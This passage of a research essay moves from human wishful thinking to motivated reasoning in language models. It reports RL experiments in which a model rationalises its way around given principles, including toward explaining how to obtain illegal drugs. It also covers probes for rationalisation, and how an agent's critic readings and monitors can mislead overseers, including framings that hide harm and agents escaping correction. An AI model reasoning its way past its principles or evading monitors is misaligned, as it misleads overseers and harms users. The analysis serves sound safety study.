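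This difference may explain why earlier laboratory studies, almost all of which used gains, disagreed so much. One unpublished study found wishful thinking, but a later replication attempt found pessimism. Another study found wishful thinking in one of three tasks. Krizan and Windschitl's meta-analysis (2007) found that desire affected people's predictions but not their stated probabilities or confidence. In the shock experiment, by contrast, participants also reported their confidence under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty, and the bias was about the same size.

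Anxiety also appeared to work differently than in Byrnes's example of the worried parent. Among 625 participants, those who reported more anxiety about losing money tended to show more wishful thinking. The evidence was weak, though somewhat stronger when the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions difficult. So anxiety doesn't reliably make people believe the worst. The two cases may differ because the parent and the participant have different amounts of time, or because the participant still dreads the shock while believing it probably won't come.

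People also differ consistently in how much wishful thinking they show. When the researchers split each person's trials in half, the amount in one half had a correlation of about 0.5 with the amount in the other. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, and a minority showed the opposite bias.

### Avoiding other people's feelings

People can avoid feelings as well as unwelcome conclusions. Byrnes suggests that they avoid sympathy by looking away from a sufferer or by seeing the sufferer as unimportant. The psychologist Jamil Zaki proposed in 2014 that empathy depends on such motives. In his account, people adjust how much they notice another person's mind, share that person's feelings and try to understand them, according to what they expect to gain or lose. Empathy can strengthen friendships and improve a person's self-image, but it can also lead someone to give money away or concede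 too much in a negotiation.

In 2019, Cameron and colleagues designed the Empathy Selection Task to test whether people avoid empathy when it costs them no money and brings no reward. Participants see a series of faces and choose between two decks for each. One deck asks them to describe the person objectively, and the other asks them to feel what the person feels and write it down. Participants chose the objective deck about 70 per cent of the time and rated the empathy task as more mentally demanding.

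*Are Observers Differentially Motivated to Empathize with Stigmatized Targets?* (Vanbeneden, Woltin and Yzerbyt, 2024) reports four preregistered studies that used this task. In the first three, with 80, 107 and 298 people, participants chose freely between the tasks and again preferred describing. They chose empathy about 28, 27 and 18 per cent of the time, as calculated from the reported odds. In the fourth study, with 234 people, the researchers assigned the tasks, so it tested only how demanding each one felt.

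Mental effort explains some of this preference. Participants rated empathy as more demanding in the first, third and fourth studies. In the second, they reported no difference, yet they avoided empathy just as often as in the first. The alternative in the third study was easier, because participants only had to describe features such as age and hair colour, and this may partly explain the large gap in effort there.

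The evidence that people avoided empathy because it hurts is weaker. The faces showed pleasant or unpleasant emotions, and in the first two studies participants could see the face before choosing. If they were protecting themselves from pain, they should have avoided fearful faces more than happy ones, but the researchers found no reliable difference. The task therefore supports Zaki's claim that people choose whether to empathise, but gives little support to Byrnes's more specific idea that they avoid sympathy because another person's suffering is unpleasant.

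The studies also tested whether people avoid empathising with those they look down on. Vanbeneden and colleagues expected participants to choose empathy less often for stigmatised groups, such as rubbish collectors, drug addicts and homeless people, than for comparison groups, such as lawyers, vets and teachers. There was no detectable difference in the first two studies. In the third, participants chose empathy slightly more often for the stigmatised groups, but the researchers give this result little emphasis.

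The researchers consider it possible that participants wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, but they see two problems with this explanation. People also admire empathy, yet participants were willing to avoid it in general. And the first study had the same result even though it showed each participant faces from only one type of group, which made the comparison harder to notice. Alternatively, a job title next to a stranger's face may not provoke the contempt or fear that people feel in real encounters. In that case, the experiments provide little evidence about Byrnes's example of seeing a sufferer as unimportant.

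### When a feeling counts as evidence

In *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible* (2024), Melnikoff and Strohminger argue that desire can shape beliefs through correct inference rather than by interfering with it, because people have information that an outside observer doesn't see. When someone adopts a goal, evidence that bears on it makes them feel better or worse than they expected. They can treat this surprise, which Melnikoff and Strohminger call an affective prediction error, as further evidence.

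Bayes' rule gives the new odds that a claim $H$ is true after a feeling $f$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid f)}{P(\text{not }H\mid f)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(f\mid H)}{P(f\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Suppose two people think a defendant is equally likely to be innocent or guilty. One's job is to defend him and the other's is to prosecute him. They read the same ambiguous statement, and each is pleasantly surprised at how well it suits their side. If each considers this feeling three times as likely when their side is right as when it is wrong, and both calculate correctly, the defender will now put the chance of innocence at 75 per cent and the prosecutor will put it at 25 per cent.

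The calculation is right only if the factor of three is right. If the pleasant surprise comes from having taken a side, and would have come whether or not the defendant was innocent, the correct factor is one and neither person should change their mind. So Melnikoff and Strohminger's argument can show that a wishful thinker is consistent, but not that the resulting belief is accurate. The argument makes precise Byrnes's idea that the world model takes valence as an input, and it shares that idea's weakness, which is that a feeling is poor evidence when the person's own goals have produced it.

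Melnikoff and Strohminger report support from five experiments. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, tried to recompute the results from the original data. They reproduced the results of the first two experiments after rewriting part of the code, and some of the results of the third. The findings of these three experiments also held when they put back participants who had failed attention checks. They found no data or code for the fourth experiment and could only partly reproduce the fifth. Their check is useful evidence that the analysis is sound, but it involved no new participants.

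The affect heuristic is an older example of people relying on feelings in place of evidence. Finucane and colleagues found that people tended to see a technology as either safe and beneficial or risky and useless, especially when they had to answer quickly. The researchers thought this was a mistake, because a technology that is both risky and useless shouldn't be in wide use, so risks and benefits ought to rise together. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes says the result has replicated, but he thinks people, especially those in a hurry, may have read the question as asking whether the technology was good overall.

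If he is right, the effect should be weaker when questions are harder to read this way. For example, researchers could ask how many deaths a technology causes each year and pay for accurate answers. His objection has much less force against the shock experiment, because people would have trouble mistaking a question about left or right for one about good or bad.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that desire acts after inference. In his model, people first estimate how likely each hypothesis is, using Bayes' rule, and then unconsciously choose the belief with the highest expected value. Pascal's wager has the same structure, since it recommends belief in God for what belief might bring. In one of Rigoli's examples, a person puts the probability of dramatic climate change at only 20 per cent. Believing in it has a value of 10 if it is real and 2 if it isn't, for an expected value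 of

$$0.2\times10 + 0.8\times2 = 3.6.$$

If believing that it is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person will believe in climate change.

Rigoli's paper presents a theory and no new experiment, but the work on shocks and losses offers a way to test it. Suppose that believing a pattern was safe brings comfort worth $B$ and that a correct answer brings a prize $M$. If $p$ is the probability that the pattern was threatening, the person should believe it was safe whenever

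$$p < \frac12 + \frac{B}{2M}.$$

If the comfort is worth 40 per cent of the prize, the person will believe the pattern was safe until $p$ reaches 0.7. With a prize 200 times larger, the threshold should fall to 0.501 and the bias should almost disappear. Engelmann's team tested that increase in two experiments, and it didn't significantly reduce the gap in either. Rigoli could reply that prizes of this kind don't affect the unconscious choice, but he would then need to specify in his model which values do.

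The two Bayesian models also make different predictions about what would stop the bias. Suppose a participant learns that a pill or some music caused their good mood. If they had been using the mood as evidence, they should now discount it and change their belief. On Rigoli's model, learning the cause should not affect the belief unless it also changes what they stand to gain from it.

### Persuasion or by-product

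These models describe how desire might affect belief, but they don't explain why brains work this way. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, since someone who believes a false claim doesn't have to hide a lie. On Byrnes's account, the bias is mainly a by-product of choosing thoughts by their value, and it would appear even in an agent that has always been alone, with no one to persuade.

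The persuasion account has some direct support. Schwardmann and van der Weele found in 2019 that people deceive themselves when they want to be persuasive. A study of people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the Covid-19 pandemic found that they underestimated the risk to others rather than to themselves. This suggests they wanted to justify their behaviour more than to feel safe.

Participants in the shock and loss experiments showed the bias even though they had nobody to persuade about the tilt of a patch, so wishful thinking doesn't require an audience in the moment. The persuasion account could still be right, because a habit that evolved for arguments with other people might also operate when someone is alone. Neither account easily explains why losses produced the bias and gains did not, since people can want to persuade others of good news and a pleasant thought should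 benefit from its valence.

A better experiment would vary the audience and the threat separately. Participants would examine the same ambiguous evidence, and some would expect to argue for a conclusion afterwards. Some of these conclusions would be ones they privately hoped were false, such as that their own health is poor. Participants would also give private estimates and be paid for accuracy. The persuasion account would gain support if these estimates moved towards the conclusion they had to defend, while a move towards whichever conclusion was less frightening would favour the by-product account.

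Even a clear effect of the audience might not show which of the two accounts is right. Someone who wants to win an argument finds the thought of winning attractive, so Byrnes's mechanism could also push them towards the position they have to defend. The example of the child who pretends to be unable to pick up a bowl fits both accounts.

The accounts differ more clearly about agents whose ancestors never had to persuade anyone. An animal that lives alone could take a version of the shock task, with food for correct answers. If it misread ambiguous signs of danger as safe more often than the consequences of errors could justify, persuasion could not be the original cause. Dayan and Huys's simulated agent had no audience and still became too optimistic because it stopped following unpleasant thoughts, though this depended on its initial estimates. Researchers could also test artificial agents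 that learn from reward, by choosing what the reward depends on and checking whether the agents' reasoning starts to favour conclusions that earn it.

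## Motivated reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement

Howe and Carroll (2025) ran a test of this kind in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, using Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. Like many language models, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the researchers could read how it reached its conclusion.

### Rewarding a choice and then forbidding it

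Howe and Carroll trained the model in five ways. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. In the other four, a user had to choose between two options, and they rewarded the model for recommending the safe, the risky, the immediate or the delayed one. Each training set had 230 to 238 examples.

For each request, the model wrote 16 responses, each with some reasoning followed by an answer. For the choices, the score depended on which option the answer recommended. For the harmful requests, another copy of Llama played a malicious user and rated each response from 1 to 10. Training then made the model more likely to write responses like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write responses like the lowest-scoring one. The average score usually reached the maximum within ten rounds.

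The researchers then tested the model on new requests and added a "constitution" to the prompt, a short list of principles that contradicted what the model had learned. The constitution had not appeared in training, so the model had never been rewarded for misreading it.

In one test, a visitor to a Zen retreat could take a path to a garden that might contain treasure or a path to a bamboo grove that certainly contained mindfulness tools. Under the constitution, the model was supposed to recommend the option with the highest potential payoff. The model that had learned to prefer safety recommended the grove and justified this as following the payoff principle, since the highest potential reward was "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". With the opposite training and the opposite constitution, the model recommended the garden and argued that the treasure was worth the risk.

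In one harmful request, a user asked how to get illegal drugs without being caught. After one round of training, the model reasoned that the request was harmful and planned to warn the user about drugs. After four rounds, it reasoned that the request did not explicitly promote harm to anyone, so the principle of harmlessness did not rule it out, and it planned to answer.

All five versions of the model followed the constitution less as training went on. The safety-trained model followed the constitution that favoured risk almost 60 per cent of the time at one early step, well above 40 per cent at the next, and less and less after that.

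The prompt partly explains the motivated reasoning. In the four choice settings, Howe and Carroll told the model to state its preferred option first and then explain how each principle "supports your choice", which is close to asking for a rationalisation. They used this order because it produced more motivated reasoning. When they told the model to apply the principles strictly instead, it followed them more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on. The harmful requests are better evidence, because there they asked the model to analyse the principles before giving any plan.

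The model may also have known how to rationalise before the experiment began, because language models learn from human writing, which contains much motivated reasoning. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) found signs of it without rewarding any conclusion. The researchers assigned eight models political or demographic personas, which made the models up to 9 per cent worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90 per cent more likely to evaluate evidence on gun control correctly when the evidence suited the persona's politics.

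The model in Howe and Carroll's experiment may have already learned from human writing how to defend a conclusion, and the rewards may have taught it only which conclusion to defend. For the same reason, the experiment can't settle whether self-deception exists to persuade others. Howe and Carroll told the model in the prompt that the user would not see its reasoning, but it had learned to argue from the writing of people who did have audiences.

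### How well another model recognised it

Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average rating rose over training in all five settings.

Getting the judge's sensitivity right was difficult. With an earlier version of its instructions, it missed 20 per cent of the motivated reasoning, and the researchers had to use the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the missed cases. With the final version, it classed too much reasoning as motivated. At one early step, the safety-trained model obeyed almost 60 per cent of the time, but the judge rated only 45 per cent of its reasoning as mostly genuine or better. At another, the model obeyed well above 40 per cent of the time, and only 35 per cent of its reasoning received that rating.

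The ratings also depend partly on obedience, because the judge's instructions listed ignoring the constitution as a sign that reasoning wasn't genuine. A model that simply said it would break the rules might get a bad rating without rationalising anything, so the transcripts are more convincing than the ratings.

In another test, the judge saw the constitution, the request and the reasoning, and had to decide whether the model's answer was correct. One constitution required the model to choose the greatest long-term benefit, and the options were a fine katana now or a legendary sword in a year. The model recommended the katana, partly because the sword might no longer be needed by then. The judge accepted this as a reasonable interpretation and marked the answer correct. The judge rarely made such mistakes, but it marked the same answers wrong when it didn't see the reasoning, so reading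 the reasoning had made its verdicts worse.

### Signs before the reasoning begins

A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. Researchers can look for the missing influence in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this in *Catching rationalization in the act* with three small open models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B.

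The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer supposedly from the model itself, or a label in the prompt's formatting. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, aligned if it would have given that answer anyway, and resistant if it kept a different answer. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random variation between runs did not cause the switches.

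Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, small separate programs that predict these categories from the activations, and tested them on different questions. For the expert's opinion and the formatting label, they excluded responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", so that the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting an open admission.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 65 to 82 per cent. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random motivated case than to a random case of another kind, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

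Telling motivated cases from aligned ones is harder, because the model gives the hinted answer in both. On this task, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning outperformed it, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama.

The researchers also used probes to try to identify, from the model's activations, which answer the hint had suggested. For Qwen on one set of questions, a probe succeeded 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning, barely more often than chance in the middle, and 95 per cent of the time near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it settles on an answer. But for Qwen and Gemma, probes could often recover the hint even when the model had rejected it, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it changed the answer.

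"Motivated" is also a loose term for this experiment. An expert's opinion is evidence, and deferring to it isn't wishful thinking. The responses resemble rationalisation because they justify the answer as though the hint had played no part. The early probes might be detecting uncertainty, since a hint can more easily change a model's answer when the model is unsure. Testing them on questions about which the model is equally unsure would help check this. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that they don't know which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the behaviour.

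One result does resemble the human experiments, in which people showed more wishful thinking when the pattern was hard to see. The hints changed more answers to common-sense questions than to algebra problems, where a calculation leaves less room for interpretation.

### Predictions of success inside language models

Byrnes's agent has a critic that forecasts how well its current thought will turn out. Language models compute something that can serve a similar purpose, according to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026). The researchers used temporal difference learning, which Byrnes's valence critic also relies on, to train a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether the model will solve a problem. The probe worked about equally well when given less than 1 per cent of a layer's activations. Xu and colleagues call the neurons with these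 activations "value neurons", by analogy with the brain.

The probe's predictions before the model began its answer were modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems. Predicting from the length of the question alone gave an AUC of 0.62, and predicting from the models' own stated confidence gave 0.52, barely better than chance. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the probe on both sets. The probe's average may also be slightly too high, because the researchers report the result for whichever number of neurons worked best. On another set of mathematics problems, the AUC at the end of the answer was mostly above 0.8.

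These figures show that the activations contain information about success, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Xu and colleagues took a model that normally solved 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems and set its value neurons to zero in one early layer at a time. Accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent on average across four layers. It was 74.6 per cent when they removed the same number of random neurons instead, and 76.4 per cent when they removed neurons that helped another probe predict the next word.

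The damage was mostly to reasoning. These are the results for one layer:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2 | 24.2 |

One would expect this pattern if the model used the predictions to guide its reasoning, but also if the same neurons carried something else that reasoning needs, such as intermediate results. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different responses might pick out different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. A control for very large activations caused almost no damage, which makes large activations a less likely explanation.

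Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created most of these neurons. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement. They selected the top 1 per cent of neurons in each model. The neurons shared by the base model and each version made up 28 or 29 per cent of their two sets combined, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance.

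### Letting a probe choose the next step

Xu and colleagues also built something close to a live critic. They had the model finish each problem several times from each point in its reasoning, and used the results to estimate how much each paragraph changed the chance of a correct answer. They then trained a second probe to predict this change from the model's activations. On new problems, the model wrote four candidates for each step, and the probe picked one.

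Across three models, using the probe to choose among four candidates solved 72.3 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 66.1 per cent for random choice. The next best method, which used the model's own estimate that a candidate was correct, solved 67.3 per cent. Normal generation, in which the model always takes the most likely next word, solved 61.3 per cent, so random choice alone achieved nearly half of the probe's gain over normal generation. A probe trained on one set of problems also raised accuracy on an easier set from 90.7 to 94.4 per cent.

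A learned critic can therefore improve reasoning as it happens, even though this one was far from accurate. For one of the models, the correlation between the critic's predictions and the estimated changes in the chance of success averaged only 0.28 across layers, even among paragraphs where the change was substantial.

This was a mild test of the problem with such critics. When a critic picks the best of four equally good candidates, the winner's score is too high by only about $1.03s$ on average, where $s$ is again the standard deviation of the critic's errors, whereas Bakshi and Bose's robot planner chose among 256 candidates. Xu and colleagues also did not train the model to write steps that the probe would score highly, and they don't report whether the probe overrated the steps it chose. Repeating the experiment with hundreds of candidates, and then with such training, would show whether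 the gains persist.

### What changes when the critic stays on

In Howe and Carroll's training, the score came after the model had finished its response, and it applied to the response as a whole. The simplest form of reinforcement learning shows why this can encourage bad arguments. Let $x$ be the request, $z$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, and let the reward $R$ depend only on the answer. If $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, training changes the model in the direction

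$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(a)\,\bigl(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,z)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first gradient makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the answer more likely given that reasoning. The same reward multiplies both, so a poor argument that ends in a rewarded answer is reinforced as much as a good one. Howe and Carroll used a different update rule, but it also treated each response as a unit.

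Some training methods add a value network, which estimates how well a response is going. These estimates help calculate the changes to the model, but the model doesn't need them to write text, so developers can discard the network after training. No separate critic then scores the model's reasoning unless someone adds one, as Xu and colleagues did.

In Byrnes's agent, the critic's verdict decides whether each thought continues. Suppose half of all lines of reasoning about some question lead to a welcome conclusion. A language model that writes out one of them will reach that conclusion half the time, unless training has already changed its habits. An agent that drops each unwelcome line and tries again, up to five lines in all, will reach it with probability

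$$1-0.5^5\approx0.97.$$

An agent can search for thoughts that please its learned critic without further training, provided the critic can predict where a line of thought will lead. The language model in Howe and Carroll's tests did not do this kind of search while answering.

Their main result should still carry over, because the thought generator in Byrnes's agent also learns to produce whatever has scored well. If rewarding conclusions can distort a model's arguments when the reward comes only at the end, an agent whose every thought is scored has at least as much opportunity to learn the same habit. The effect could be weaker if the agent keeps learning from what happens afterwards. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, so a user's bad experience with its advice doesn't correct it, whereas ground truth can keep correcting a critic that is still learning.

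An agent with live critics might not argue around a new instruction in the same way. For Llama, the instruction was a few lines of text set against a habit that ten rounds of training had strengthened. In Byrnes's model, the thought of breaking a rule can be unpleasant in itself, which would count against the plan. The outcome for his agent would depend on how much valence the instruction had acquired.

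The AUC figures for value neurons are only a rough guide to how accurate a live critic might be. They measure how well the probe separates problems the model will solve from problems it won't, but a planner has to compare several thoughts about the same problem. A probe can separate problems well just by detecting which ones are hard, and still be useless for comparing thoughts. The step-choosing experiment is more relevant because it compares candidates for the same step. The AUC is 0.67 before the answer and above 0.8 at the end. Although these figures come from different problems, the gap suggests that a critic will be least reliable when an agent is deciding which idea to pursue.

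None of these experiments tests whether a model learns to avoid unwelcome thoughts, which is central to Byrnes's account. Howe and Carroll's model discussed the principles it was about to break. To test avoidance, researchers could give a model a critic that can end a line of reasoning early, reward the model for certain conclusions, and measure how often it abandons a line of reasoning just before contrary evidence would come up. They could also raise the activity of the value neurons during a bad argument. If the model persisted with the argument longer, it would already have something like a live critic, even if its designers hadn't intended it to.

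## When critic readings mislead an overseer

Reading a model's reasoning isn't always a good way to check the model. The judge in Howe and Carroll's experiment accepted some wrong answers because the model had argued for them plausibly. An overseer might therefore prefer evidence from inside the system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind is looking for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as interpretability, the study of how learned systems work internally.

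Byrnes's agent comes with some internal evidence already, because its critics turn every thought into a set of numbers that a person could read.

### Answers to a fixed list of questions

Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", where "ersatz" means an inferior imitation. Real interpretability would let people understand what any part of a learned system was doing and why. A bank of critics only gives readings on what its designers chose in advance, such as whether a thought involves eating or something that has gone with eating in the past. The steering subsystem relies on these readings because it doesn't understand paintings or tax law. An overseer who can't follow the agent's thoughts is in a similar position and could use the same readings.

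A single critic would be almost useless to an overseer, as Byrnes explains in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), an early version of the idea. Suppose the overseer finds that an agent is thinking about its own thinking. The agent might be planning to sabotage the tools people use to inspect it, or it might be improving its reasoning in a way they would welcome. In both cases, the overseer would see only a high score from the critic.

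Byrnes's proposal is to split the reward into components, one for each drive, and train a critic on each. If $r_k$ is the reward from drive $k$, and thought $x$ leads to thought $x'$, the critic for that drive learns by

$$c_k(x) \leftarrow c_k(x) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_k + \gamma\,c_k(x') - c_k(x)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Adding up these updates over all the drives gives the update for a single critic that learns from the total reward. In the simplest case, then, an agent that adds up its critics' readings behaves exactly as it would with one critic. The only difference is that the overseer can see where the total came from.

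An overseer could use critic readings to identify the innate drive behind a thought without understanding the thought, even when the reward is many steps away. A thought might appeal to the agent because it follows a habit that helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with fixing code, and so on through ten more links to the drive. The credit from that drive stays with its own critic through every link. The readings could also show whether a plan appealed to the agent because of yesterday's instruction or last week's.

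People often lack this information about themselves. Byrnes imagines a man who considers himself a football fan and has never realised that he took up football to fit in with his friends. If an alien removed his desire for their admiration, he would stop watching over the following weeks and months. With separate readings, an observer could have seen from the start that the thought of a match appealed to him because of that desire.

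The method only covers thoughts that the critics evaluate. Byrnes concedes that an agent might sometimes act from habit without considering what it is doing. He worries less about this because he thinks agents become really dangerous when they come up with clever new plans, and they would almost certainly use their critics to do that.

Extra critics may also need little computation. In 2021, Byrnes guessed that splitting the reward would add a few per cent to the computation required. He later imagined adding 30,000 silent critics, one for each word in the dictionary, whose readings would go to the programmers and have no effect on the agent. Engineers have built similar systems. Horde, a 2011 design by Sutton and colleagues, learned to predict many signals other than reward. A reader of Byrnes's proposal pointed out that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had extra prediction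 outputs that its developers used mostly for diagnosis.

### The problem of inner alignment

Suppose the critic readings indicate that a very powerful agent's plan almost certainly won't violate human norms. Byrnes says that whether to trust those readings is essentially the inner alignment problem, which remains unsolved.

He defines the term in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, which he last revised in January 2026. An agent is inner-aligned if the valence of an imagined plan matches the reward the plan would bring. It is outer-aligned if the reward matches what the designers intended. An agent needs both to pursue the designers' goals.

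Other researchers use the term *inner alignment* slightly differently. It comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, which discusses trained systems that pursue their own objectives. According to the Alignment Forum's *inner alignment* page, the problem is to make those objectives match the objective of the training process. If evolution is the training process and humans are the trained systems, the objectives don't match, because humans use birth control and still enjoy sex. Byrnes instead compares two parts of one agent, its fixed reward function and its learned critics.

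Training doesn't guarantee inner alignment, because many different critics would fit the same history of rewards but disagree about new plans. A critic evaluates an unfamiliar thought by comparing parts of it with older thoughts that it got feedback on. It is therefore most likely to be wrong about original ideas, which are what people want from a very capable agent.

Ground truth can correct such errors after the agent acts, but *Reward Function Design* (2025) points out that this is too late for some plans. An agent that has already copied itself to another computer, or rewritten its own reward function, may be beyond correction. In those cases, the overseer has to rely on the critic's reading from before the action, when the critic has had no feedback on anything similar.

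### A promised delivery

Critic readings can mislead an overseer even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. In an invented example, a firm has promised a shop a batch of bicycle brakes by Friday, and the agent that manages production can finish on time only by skipping the final test. The agent's three critics forecast task progress, honesty and harm. A positive reading counts in favour of a plan, so a plan that is likely to hurt somebody gets a negative reading for harm. The steering subsystem adds up the three readings.

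| What the agent thinks | What it would do | Task | Honesty | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ship untested" | Skip the test | 5 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| "Deliver on the promised date" | Skip the test | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| "Test and deliver late" | Run the test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If the agent thinks of the plan as "ship untested", the missing test is part of the thought. The honesty critic responds to the shop's false belief that the brakes have passed, and the harm critic responds to the chance of an accident. "Deliver on the promised date" leads to the same actions but draws attention to keeping a promise, which is usually honest and harmless. This framing scores 8, compared with 5 for the plan to run the test.

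An overseer who investigates negative readings won't see any for the winning thought, though two would have appeared if the agent had thought of the plan as "ship untested". Checking a record of the agent's earlier thoughts might not help either. If the thought generator has learned which framings score well, it may never have produced that one.

Giving harm more weight may not prevent such choices. Byrnes thinks it would be very valuable to be able to redirect an agent immediately by changing the weights, though he expects an agent with long-term goals to want control of them itself. In this example, tripling the weight on harm lowers "ship untested" to −4 and raises "test and deliver late" to 7. "Deliver on the promised date" still scores highest, at 8, because its reading for harm is 0 and the extra weight doesn't change its total. The overseer would have to more than quadruple the weight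 before the agent chose to run the test. Byrnes also suggests judging each plan by its lowest reading. That rule would favour the test by 1 to 0, but only until the agent found a framing with a better reading for harm.

### Why a plan appealed and what it will do

The readings of 6 for the task, 2 for honesty and 0 for harm correctly explain why the agent chose the plan. It wanted to finish the job and keep a promise, and the prospect of hurting someone played no part. But if the readings for "ship untested" were the accurate ones, these numbers are a poor forecast of what will happen, because they are too high by 1 for the task, 5 for honesty and 2 for harm.

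A human manager who made this decision might truthfully say that she only wanted to keep her word, but a cyclist could still crash when the brakes failed.

An overseer has reason to use the readings both to explain the agent's motives and to forecast what its plans will do. Knowing the motives can help the overseer distinguish an agent that cuts corners to please a customer from one that is attracted to causing harm, and these agents need different corrections. But someone deciding whether to ship the brakes needs a forecast. An overseer who treats the explanation as a forecast will approve dangerous plans whenever the agent has found a good reason for them.

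The readings can explain the choice correctly even if the critics are wrong, because the steering subsystem used those readings to compute the total of 8. A mistaken reading influences the agent as much as an accurate one. Tracing the motive back to a drive is less certain, since part of a reading of 6 may be an error that no past reward accounts for. The readings also explain only why the winning thought won, not why the agent was thinking about its promise instead of the test.

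### Critics that affect the choice

Selection inflates the reading of every critic that contributes to the total, and the overseer sees the inflated readings.

We can calculate how the error divides among the critics. Suppose the agent considers $n$ framings of one plan. Critic $k$ has weight $w_k$ and makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s_k$, independently of the other critics and for each framing. On average, its reading for the winning framing is too high by

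$$m_n\,\frac{w_k s_k^2}{\sqrt{w_1^2s_1^2+w_2^2s_2^2+\dots}},$$

where $m_n$ is the multiplier from the earlier selection formula, or 2.51 for a hundred framings. With three equally weighted critics that all have the same standard deviation $s$, each reading is too high by about $1.45s$.

Now suppose the designers double the weight on honesty because they think it matters most. The honesty reading for the winning framing is then too high by $2.05s$, and the other two by only $1.02s$. The extra weight makes a high honesty reading less reliable for the overseer, because the winning framing was selected more heavily for its honesty score. The agent may still behave more honestly than before, since the extra weight also favours plans that really are honest.

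The error also grows with $s_k^2$, so the least accurate critics contribute disproportionately to it. If one of the three critics has errors twice as large as the others, and all the weights are equal, its reading is too high by $4.09s$ and each of the others by $1.02s$, where $s$ is now the standard deviation of the more accurate critics' errors.

### Silent critics

A silent critic avoids this direct selection because the agent's choice doesn't depend on the critic's reading. The thought generator also gets no reward for raising that reading. If the silent critic's errors are unrelated to those of the critics that determine valence, its reading for the winning framing will be right on average.

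However, its errors probably will be related to theirs. All the critics receive the same thought, built from the same world model, and they may have learned from the same examples. A framing that makes untested brakes sound routine could mislead a silent harm critic along with the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the silent critic's errors and the errors in the total score, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the silent critic's errors, its reading for the winner is too high on average by

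$$\rho\,m_n\,s.$$

With a correlation of 0.5 and a hundred framings, this comes to $1.25s$, almost as much as the $1.45s$ for a critic that helps choose the framing. The 0.5 is an assumption, but it doesn't require much overlap. If there are three equally weighted live critics with independent errors of the same size, a correlation of 0.29 with each is enough.

An error of this size could make an alarm unreliable. Suppose the correct harm reading for a plan is −2, the silent critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the overseer investigates any plan that scores below −1. The critic will raise the alarm 84 per cent of the time if we pick one of the hundred framings at random, but only about 39 per cent of the time if the agent chooses the framing. An engineer who tested the critic on random thoughts would find the higher figure and could easily overestimate how much protection the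 critic gave. Bakshi and Bose's robot scorer had a similar weakness.

The inherited error is smaller when the plans differ in quality, because some of the winning plan's lead is then real. When true values vary as much as the errors in the total score, the inherited error falls from $1.25s$ to $0.89s$. A lower correlation would also reduce it, so a silent critic that learned from different examples might be more useful than a second one of the same kind.

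A silent critic's reading didn't influence the agent's choice, so it can't be used to explain the agent's motives. An overseer can use the reading only as a forecast or as a description of what the thought contains. Probes in language models have the same limitation, as Mirtaheri and Belkin found with hints that the model rejected.

Whether a critic flags a problem also depends on how people use its readings. A system trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection rather than stop the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. *The Story So Far* makes this point about penalising an AI's thoughts.

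### Accurate readings of incomplete thoughts

A critic can also mislead the overseer without making a mistake, because it evaluates a thought, and that thought may leave out the harm.

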